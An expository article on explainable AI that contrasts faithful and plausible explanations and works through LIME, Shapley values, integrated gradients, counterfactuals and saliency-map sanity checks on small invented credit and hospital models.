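# Explaining AI outputs: testing what a model has learned and supporting the people who decide

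## What does it mean to explain an AI system's output?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It began with the expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from rules people had written by hand. Interest slowed, then picked up again in the 2010s as systems that learn from data began to advise doctors, lenders and courts. Expert systems could print the rules they had applied, but learned systems usually can't provide such a simple explanation, so researchers have devised many methods for explaining their outputs. The terms explainability, interpretability, transparency and understandability overlap, and researchers often use them interchangeably, as Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles.

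### Models and black boxes

Most such systems are built around a trained model, which is a function that turns an input, x, into an output, f(x). The input consists of features, which are the individual items the model uses, such as a patient's age or a region of an image. The output may be a label ("ill") or a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Training searches a large family of possible functions for one whose outputs come close to the known answers, y, in a collection of past cases. The statistician Breiman (2001) described the goal as finding an f such that, for future x in a test set, f(x) predicts y well. A test set is a group of cases that the developers hold back from training, and the model's accuracy is the share of those cases it gets right.

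A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow, either because it is too complex (a neural network may contain billions of numerical settings) or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read its computation directly. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give the example of a decision tree for predicting loan defaults. The reader answers a few questions about the applicant's credit history, follows the branches, and arrives at one of seven end points, each with a prediction. The tree is right about 72% of the time, roughly as often as the best black boxes on the same data. Rudin and colleagues argue that accuracy and simplicity often don't conflict for noisy data in tables, though Breiman thought they generally do.

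A model with a simple form can still be hard to understand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that a linear model with a huge number of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a weight that is easy to read may mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.

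The usual way to explain a black box's output is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. One common form is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as highlighted regions. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output ("with £3,000 less debt, the model would have approved the loan").

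Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) illustrate local explanation with a rejected loan application and global explanation with the features that govern how galaxies form. A local explanation may not apply even to very similar inputs. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

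### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be wrong about the model and still sound right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that many researchers had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If developers train a second program to imitate explanations written by people, its text will probably be fluent and sensible, but nothing ties it to the first model's computation. The same worry applies to a language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before or with its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be coherent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate computations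 behind the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning, she may be worse off than with an obviously bad explanation, because she has no reason to look further.

Usefulness is also distinct from faithfulness, as they show with a deliberately silly example. A program explains a model's output by highlighting random meaningful words in the text when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this program than without it, because the odd-looking explanations would make them suspicious of the wrong outputs. Yet every explanation would be false, so an improvement in people's decisions does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

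Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model's computation leaves something out, and the omission will matter on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. They apply the same standard to models whose designers call them interpretable, and they regard that description as a claim to check.

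### Why this and not that

So far, "explanation" has meant an account of a computation. When people ask each other why, they usually want something much narrower. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question. He reports that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even if they never mention Q. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

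Whether an explanation is good depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was to leave the door closed. It isn't a good answer if the questioner was wondering why she didn't switch on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either action.

Miller applies the idea to AI with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why the program labeled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The explanation doesn't need to mention eyes or wings. But if someone asks why it labeled another picture a beetle rather than a fly, the leg count doesn't help, because both have six. In Miller's table of features, those two differ only in the number of eyes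 (two for the beetle, five for the fly).

An explanation in the everyday sense therefore takes more than a complete list of everything that contributed to an output. Miller calls such a list causal attribution and thinks much of XAI has stopped there. People expect someone to select the one or two causes that separate the fact from the foil and to fit them to what the listener already knows. This makes the designer's job easier in one respect, because finding a difference takes less work than finding every cause. But people often leave the foil unsaid, and then the designer needs some way to guess it.

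Some philosophers doubt that every why-question implies a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and that a proper answer must then trace an unbroken causal chain. The dispute hardly matters for a doctor surprised by a recommendation, because the diagnosis she expected is the foil. It may matter more for a scientist who wants to know how a model works in general.

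The disagreement about persuasion is sharper. Miller allows that when the aim is to win a person's trust, convincing her that a decision is correct may sometimes matter more than telling her its true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects this because the person asking wants to understand the decision process, and a system built to persuade her works against that aim. The objection seems right whenever the output might be wrong, and that covers nearly every case in which someone would ask for an explanation.

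### Who asks, and for what

Many AI systems run without explaining their outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. People accept such systems either because mistakes do little harm or because the systems have been studied and used long enough to be trusted. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, meaning that the objective designers gave the model leaves out something people care about. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position. By contrast, nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or write a formula for fair lending that covers biases no one has thought of yet.

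Lipton had reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier but drew a more sceptical conclusion. People ask for interpretability when accuracy on a test set doesn't capture what they want from a model, but they want different things. They may want grounds for trust, clues about causes in the world, assurance that the model will still work in a new setting, extra information for their own decisions, or decisions that are fair and open to challenge. A method that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the rest, so Lipton asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to say in which sense. The field has not converged since. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, cite a review by Timo Speith that found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating XAI systems across 160 publications.

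It is easier to keep the aims apart by looking at who is asking.

A person deciding a case, such as a doctor or a loan officer, may have only a few minutes to consider an AI system's output. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, observes that she makes two judgements at once. One is about the world, such as what is wrong with a patient. The other is about why the AI system f gave this output for this input, and whether that is a good reason. An explanation of the model informs the second judgement directly and the first only indirectly. Most of all, she needs to know whether to accept this particular output. She can err by accepting a wrong output, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting a correct one.

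The person affected by the decision may never see the system. A refused borrower wants to know whether the refusal was legitimate, how to contest it and perhaps what to do differently next time. Lipton argues that an explanation can serve this purpose only if it rests on claims that could be proved false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they are.

Developers want to find faults and repair them. They can rerun the model on altered inputs as often as they like, and a misleading explanation wastes some of their time. Researchers may have days to study a model, as Doshi-Velez and Kim note, and usually want a global explanation. They may be interested in the model itself or in the part of the world that the data describe. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) stress that the relation between features and the model's outputs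 differs from the relation between features and true outcomes. Post-hoc explanations describe the model's outputs.

Developers and researchers can therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it, but the doctor usually has to act before anyone can do so.

### A model's hypothesis

A trained model has learned some relation f between inputs and outputs, including which features it relies on. This relation is the model's hypothesis, in the sense that it amounts to a general claim ("patients whose lungs look like this are ill") that may or may not hold in future cases. The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything. Nobody wrote the claim down, and people can't read it directly from a black-box model.

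A model's accuracy does not reveal what the model relies on. In an invented example, a hospital uses two models to classify chest scans from 50 ill patients and 50 healthy ones. Model A relies on signs in the lungs and classifies 90 scans correctly. Model B relies on a small mark that one of the scanners leaves on its images. The mark is on the scans of 45 ill patients, perhaps because staff send the sickest people to that scanner, and 5 healthy ones. B outputs "ill" whenever the mark is present and "healthy" otherwise, so it also classifies 90 scans correctly, 45 from ill patients and 45 from healthy ones.

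At a second hospital, the mark is unrelated to illness, and 25 patients in each group have it. B now classifies 25 ill patients and 25 healthy ones correctly, which is no better than chance. If lung signs look the same there, A still classifies 90 patients correctly.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with the mark | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Healthy patients with the mark | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
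| Model A (lungs) correct | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Model B (mark) correct | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the model will be used. No accuracy score from the first hospital would have exposed it. Neither a held-out test set nor more scans from the same building would help, because the mark would appear in them in about the same proportions. Comparing the two models patient by patient might not help either. Each model errs on 10 patients, so they disagree about 20 at most. If they err on the same 10, their outputs are identical for every patient in the hospital, and the complete record of outputs fits both hypotheses.

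The usual way of testing models assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, but Rudin and colleagues note that in the real world they often don't. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call benchmark scores behavioural snapshots. They argue that interpretation, if people could trust it, would be a richer form of evaluation that could detect faulty mechanisms behind outputs that look fine.

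Suppose someone has a faithful explanation of B, which is that it output "ill" because of the mark. This is very useful to a developer, who can cover the mark, run the model again and see whether the output changes. It is less useful than it seems to a doctor with one patient. She needs to know B's reliability, meaning how well its outputs match the true outcomes in the cases where it is used. When B outputs "ill", it is right 45 times in 50 at the first hospital and 25 times in 50 at the second. The explanation is the same at both. It may well make her suspicious, but it doesn't include either rate or any information about the patient's lungs.

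### The Rashomon effect

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example is choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear equation. There are about 140,000 ways to choose, and many of the resulting equations will generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. He gives three possible equations, in which only one variable appears more than once, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting values and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

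Researchers now call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it by a relative tolerance, which one can write as

$$R_\varepsilon = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, L(f^*) \}$$

where F is the family of functions under consideration, L(f) is the loss (a measure of a model's error), f* is the best model found so far, and ε is a small number such as 0.01.

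The effect also appears in real data. Rudin and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to predict who would default, using credit records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. All seven were between 70% and 74% accurate, with margins of error of about two points. For four of the kinds, the researchers then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling an external estimate of the applicant's risk raised the loss of one model, built from many decision trees, by 18%, but raised the loss of a logistic regression (a standard linear method) by only 2%. The logistic regression depended more on how much of their available credit applicants had used, and scrambling that feature raised its loss by 23%. Scrambling the same feature made no difference to a third model, which relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. If three lenders each used a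 different one of these models, applicants who asked what counts most could get three different answers, each faithful to the lender's model.

Rudin and colleagues explain that statistical learning theory supports the view that it hardly matters which of several equally accurate models a lender uses, provided the models are equally complex and the data keep coming from the same source. The choice begins to matter when the source changes, as between the two hospitals. Noise seems to make the choice matter more, because the data rule out fewer rival models when outcomes depend partly on chance, as with loan defaults or reoffending.

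*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, since another training run could have produced an equally valid model that works differently inside. How much this matters depends on who wants the explanation. A hospital that has installed model B needs to know what B does, and the models it might have installed instead are irrelevant. The problem is much more serious for someone who hopes to learn from B what illness looks like, because the data that led to B supported A just as well.

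## How do post-hoc methods explain a single output?

A post-hoc method takes a trained model f and one input x, and produces something much smaller than the model, such as a list of numbers or an altered copy of the input. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare such explanations to statistics. An explanation compresses a function much as an average compresses a dataset into one number. To use an average properly, people need to know what was averaged. They also need to know which question an explanation answers, because methods with similar-looking results often answer different questions.

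### A credit model with two features

A hypothetical lender uses a model, C, to predict the risk that an applicant will default. The model has two features: whether she has missed a payment, and whether her employment record is short. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Long employment record | 10% | 30% |
| Short employment record | 20% | 60% |

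One applicant has both a missed payment and a short employment record, so the model puts her risk at 60% and the lender refuses her. A missed payment alone adds 20 points to the baseline risk of 10%, and a short employment record alone adds 10. Together they add 50 points rather than 30. The extra 20 points are an interaction, meaning that they appear only when both factors are present. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle those 20 points.

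The simplest way to explain the 60% is to remove one factor, run the model again and see how far the output falls. Without the missed payment the risk is 20%, a fall of 40 points. Without the short employment record it is 30%, a fall of 30. The two falls add up to 70 points, although removing both factors lowers the risk by only 50. Removing either factor also removes the interaction between them, so its 20 points are counted twice. Each fall measures the effect of removing one factor alone, so the falls don't have to add up to the effect of removing both.

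### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME approximates a black box near one input with a model simple enough to read, usually a weighted sum of a few features. It needs only the black box's outputs, so it works with any kind of model.

The procedure first divides the input into components that it can switch on or off, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the input with random components switched off (a patch turns grey, for instance) and runs the black box on every copy. Copies close to the original get more weight than distant ones. Finally, it finds the simple model g that best reproduces the black box's outputs on the weighted copies:

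$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the original, σ sets how quickly the weight drops with distance, and Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to cap the number of features in g. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

With model C there are only four possible copies, so the fit is easy to work out. Suppose the applicant's own data get a weight of 1, the copies with one factor removed get 1/4 each, and the copy with both removed gets 1/16. The best-fitting formula is then

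$$g = -2.8 + 36\,z_1 + 26\,z_2$$

where z₁ is 1 if there is a missed payment, z₂ is 1 if the employment record is short, and both are otherwise 0. LIME therefore gives the missed payment 36 points and the short record 26. For this applicant g yields 59.2%, which is close to 60%. For someone with neither factor it yields −2.8%, which is impossible, but a local approximation doesn't have to hold that far away.

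The result depends on σ. If all four copies count equally, the coefficients are 30 and 20. If nearly all the weight goes to copies close to the applicant, the coefficients approach 40 and 30, the same numbers as removing one factor at a time. LIME finds the straight-line formula that best matches the model near this input, and the person running it decides what counts as near by choosing σ.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits. The components may be unable to express the reason for an output. If a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. The black box may also curve so sharply around the input that no straight-line formula fits. Users can detect a bad fit by comparing g with f on the altered copies. In the example, g is 3.2 points too high for each applicant with a single factor.

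### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members and the output is what they divide. The method starts from a baseline, a reference input for comparison, and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time. It records how much each switch changes the output, then averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

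A baseline applicant with neither factor has a 10% risk. If the missed payment is added first, the risk rises to 30% and then to 60%, so the missed payment adds 20 points and the short employment record adds 30. If the short record is added first, the risk rises to 20% and then to 60%, so the short record adds 10 points and the missed payment adds 40. Averaging the two orders gives 30 points for the missed payment and 20 for the short record. These add up to the full 50-point increase, with the interaction split equally between the two factors.

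For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all features, S is a group of features already switched, and v(S) is the output at that stage, measured from the baseline. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

Shapley's method is popular because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The values add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought a version of this result to machine learning under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods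 all produce explanations of the same additive form, a constant plus one number per feature. They also found that LIME's weighted fit yields exact Shapley values if the weight of a copy with |z| features switched on is

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the original input and for the baseline, so the fitted formula has to match the model at both. For model C, the formula must give 60% for the original input and 10% for the baseline, so its coefficients must add up to 50. The best-fitting coefficients are then 30 and 20.

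Each extra feature doubles the computation needed for an exact calculation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider it generally infeasible beyond 20 features, which already produce about a million groups to evaluate. Software therefore samples some of the groups or orders. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly.

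Defining what it means for a feature to be absent is harder. Most models can't run with a missing value, so the method has to fill it in. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional average, which is the model's average output over cases that share the known values. Their fast approximation fills in missing values from the data as if the features were independent, and researchers call the result an interventional value. The two versions agree when features are independent but can differ a lot otherwise.

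Merrick and Taly (2019) demonstrate this in *The Explanation Game* with a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company. The model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0, regardless of whether they lift well. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The average score is 0.9, so explaining the score of a man who lifts well means dividing the remaining 0.1 between his sex and his lifting ability. The conditional version gives 0.05 to each, because knowing that someone lifts well is enough to infer that he is a man. The interventional version gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting well.

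Merrick and Taly find the conditional result misleading, since the model discriminates by sex alone and the explanation hides half of that. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers are divided. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional values require running the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. The moving company's data, for example, include no women who lift well. Interventional values seem clearly better for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses. Conditional values suit someone who wants to know how informative a feature is about the output in a given population.

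Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the number of versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. The result holds only after someone has decided what v(S) stands for. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, point out that it also depends on which output v measures. If the output of model C is the decision (1 for refusal, 0 for approval) instead of the risk, the missed payment gets a Shapley value of 1 and the short employment record gets 0, because adding the missed payment changes the decision to refusal whichever of the two is added first.

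### Gradients and integrated gradients

For a neural network, using the gradient takes less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly, and a single backward pass computes it for all features. The earliest saliency maps displayed the size of the gradient at each pixel.

A gradient only makes sense if features can vary smoothly, so suppose model C also accepts values between 0 and 1 for each factor:

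$$f(x_1,x_2)=10+20x_1+10x_2+20x_1x_2$$

At the applicant's input, (1, 1), the gradient is 40 for the missed payment and 30 for employment. These match the results of removing one factor at a time, because the formula is linear in each feature when the other stays fixed. In a more complicated model, the two methods could give very different results.

The gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is correctly zero, because a tiny change in x has no effect on the output, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. The lender's decision is flat in the same way. A small change to a risk of 60% leaves the applicant refused, so the gradient of the decision is zero for both factors.

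Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The method picks a baseline x′, moves from it to x in a straight line, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x the full value of 1. For model C, with neither factor present at the baseline, the gradients at fraction α of the path are 20 + 20α and 10 + 20α. They average 30 and 20, which again add up to 50. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, because they include all of the function's changes along the path between them.

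These numbers equal the Shapley values only by coincidence in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on a function that outputs the smaller of two features, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first feature because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature because the output stays at 0 until both have been switched from their baseline values. They call the choice between the methods somewhat subjective.

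Integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer calculations than Shapley values need for an image with thousands of pixels. But the path from the baseline to the actual input may pass through inputs that make little sense, such as an applicant with half a missed payment.

### The choice of baseline

The same applicant can also be compared with someone who has an equally short employment record but hasn't missed a payment. The baseline output is then 20%, which leaves 40 points to explain. Both Shapley values and integrated gradients assign 40 to the missed payment and 0 to employment. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but employment no longer gets 20 points because the two people's records are equally short.

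Merrick and Taly connect this to the psychology of contrastive explanation, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also interprets Shapley values contrastively. The baseline corresponds to Miller's foil. An applicant might ask why her risk is 60% rather than the 10% of someone with a clean record, or rather than the 20% of someone who, like her, has only just started working. The correct attributions are 30 and 20 for the first question and 40 and 0 for the second.

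Many tools use a whole population as the baseline instead of one person. Merrick and Taly show that interventional Shapley values are then the average of the values from comparing the applicant with each member of that population. If half the reference applicants have neither factor and half have only a short employment record, the Shapley values are 35 and 10. They correctly add up to 45, the gap between 60% and the average reference risk of 15%, but comparing the applicant with any one of these people would give different values.

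Baselines are often chosen for convenience. A common default is to set every feature to zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Nobody has a height of zero, and zero might stand for men in one dataset and women in another. Using average values avoids that problem, but then a person of average height gets an attribution of zero for height, however heavily the model relies on it. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image, on which the network's output is close to neutral. But their formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, and the saliency map will leave out a black cat's fur even if the network recognises the cat by it.

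### Counterfactual search

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) formulated counterfactual explanation as a search for the smallest change that works. The new input, x′, has to balance two aims:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The squared term measures how far the output is from the desired output y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much a feature typically varies in the data. If incomes vary widely and missed payments are rare, dividing by MAD makes a £1,000 change in income count for less than one extra missed payment. This kind of distance also favours changing only a few features, which makes the explanation short.

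With model C, one can check each possibility. Without the missed payment, the risk is 20% and the lender approves the loan. Without the short employment record, the risk is 30% and the lender still refuses. Removing the missed payment is therefore the only single change that reverses the refusal. Removing both factors also reverses it, but changes more than necessary.

This is consistent with the Shapley values, which gave employment 20 of the 50 points, because a factor can raise the risk considerably without being able to reverse the decision by itself. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) points out that, in general, a feature with a large importance weight may have no effect on the decision.

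A model with more features usually has several counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends running the search from different random starting points and offering people a varied set, because the nearest change may be one they can't make, such as undoing a missed payment.

A single counterfactual is also weak evidence about the features it does not change. The same paper tests a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For Black students, some of the counterfactuals changed their race, which proves that the prediction depended on it. For white students, the counterfactuals left race unchanged, and anyone who saw only those might have wrongly concluded that race did not affect the predictions.

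For images, a search for the smallest change that flips a classifier's label often finds a faint pattern that people can't see. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation, and they find it with essentially the same mathematics used to find counterfactuals. A useful counterfactual therefore has to be realistic as well as close to the original input.

An anchor, the reverse of a counterfactual, is a set of feature values that keeps the output the same whatever the values of the other features. In model C, the missed payment is an anchor for refusal because the risk is above 25% with either kind of employment record.

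### Examples, concepts and circuits

Example-based explanations present similar cases from the data that led to a similar output, without scoring or changing the input's features. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, matches them to the question "What else?". The refused applicant might see three past applicants with both factors whom the lender also refused. She would learn which cases the model treats like hers, but she would have to work out what they have in common.

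Concept-based explanations use named concepts, such as stripes, instead of pixels. In one version, researchers collect pictures with and without stripes and find the pattern of the model's internal activity that separates them. They then measure how sensitive the "zebra" output is to stripes by strengthening that pattern and seeing how much the output rises. Because the researchers choose the concepts in advance, the method misses any they did not think of.

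Researchers use circuit-level explanations to find which internal parts of a network produce an output and what each part contributes. In causal tracing, for example, they add noise to a language model's internal activity until it gets a factual question wrong. They then restore the original activity in one place at a time and note where this brings back the correct answer.

### Why the answers differ

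| Method | Question | Missed payment | Short employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one factor | How far would the risk fall if only this factor were absent? | 40 | 30 |
| Gradient | How fast does the risk change with this feature at this input? | 40 | 30 |
| LIME, with the weights above | What is this feature's coefficient in the best straight-line fit near this input? | 36 | 26 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients, baseline with neither factor | How much of the 50-point gap from that baseline does this factor account for? | 30 | 20 |
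| Shapley values or integrated gradients, baseline with short employment | How much of the 40-point gap from that baseline does this factor account for? | 40 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Which smallest change reverses the refusal? | Remove | Keep |

Every entry is correct, and anyone can verify it from the four risks in model C. People go wrong when they treat the numbers as rival answers to one question, such as which factor is more important or by how much. This mistake is easy to make with real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement) across six attribution methods and four tasks.

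Sarpong and Commey think the remedy is better reporting, so that every attribution comes with its baseline and other assumptions. Bordt and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that counterfactuals and anchors have a clear meaning, but that feature attributions mostly lack one, because methods that supposedly formalise the same idea of importance give such different results. They compare attributions to the p-value, which has a correct but awkward meaning that even scientists often get wrong. The refused applicant, told that her short employment record accounts for 20 points, could easily make a similar mistake and assume that a longer record would have lowered her risk by 20 points, when it would have lowered it by 30.

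The Shapley question can be put into plain words when a model has two features, but with 30, each value is an average over more than 500 million combinations, most of which describe applicants who don't exist. Few people would want to ask that question, so Bordt and colleagues' objection gets stronger as models use more features. Reporting the baseline helps specialists but doesn't make the question more natural.

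Even a correct answer may reveal little about the rest of the model. Models D and E below, also invented, give the same outputs as C for applicants with neither factor and for those with both.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Missed payment only | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Short employment only | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Both factors | 60% | 60% | 60% |
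| Shapley values (baseline: neither factor) | 30 and 20 | 30 and 20 | 30 and 20 |
| Single changes that reverse the refusal | Missed payment | None | Either one |

An applicant who receives only the 60% and the Shapley values can't tell which of these models the lender uses, so she can't know whether any single change would have got her the loan.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a much more general result. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions a model might be, given its output for one input, to a less complex set. Gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values and anchors are not if it could be any decision tree. They become informative under extra assumptions, for example that the tree is shallow or that the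 output can't change too quickly. It also helps if the developer vouches that the explanation holds for a whole region around the input. A counterfactual is still true of the applicant it describes, but the theorem rules out inferring from her case how an arbitrarily complex model treats other people.

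## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

Anyone can check an explanation of the lender's model C, because a small table lists its output for each of the four possible inputs. A neural network has far too many possible inputs for such a table, and nobody has an independent record of why it produces its outputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if researchers knew which features mattered to a network, they wouldn't need a method for estimating it. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures how plausible it is, not whether it is true of the model. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, adds that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate explanations, or even on whether a true explanation exists to compare them with.

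Researchers can sometimes get around this by planting a shortcut in the training data, as the next section describes. Most tests of faithfulness are less direct. Researchers predict what should happen if an explanation is faithful, then check whether it does.

### Randomising the network

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers erases what the network learned, so a faithful saliency map should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by randomising a trained image classifier one layer at a time, starting from the output, and comparing the saliency map at each stage with the original.

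In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the shuffled labels (theirs learned more than 95% of them), but it does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on shuffled diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

The plain gradient and GradCAM both passed the two tests. GradCAM computes gradients at a late layer of the network and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. In the first test, its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without using a model.

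A bird was still recognisable in its integrated gradients map after several stages of randomisation. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the sign of each attribution, but when they included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image is visible in the map whatever the weights are. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background will always appear as a digit. Someone who judged the map by eye could easily mistake this for evidence about the network.

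A method's failure may depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test with images of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network differed from those for a random one, so it passed.

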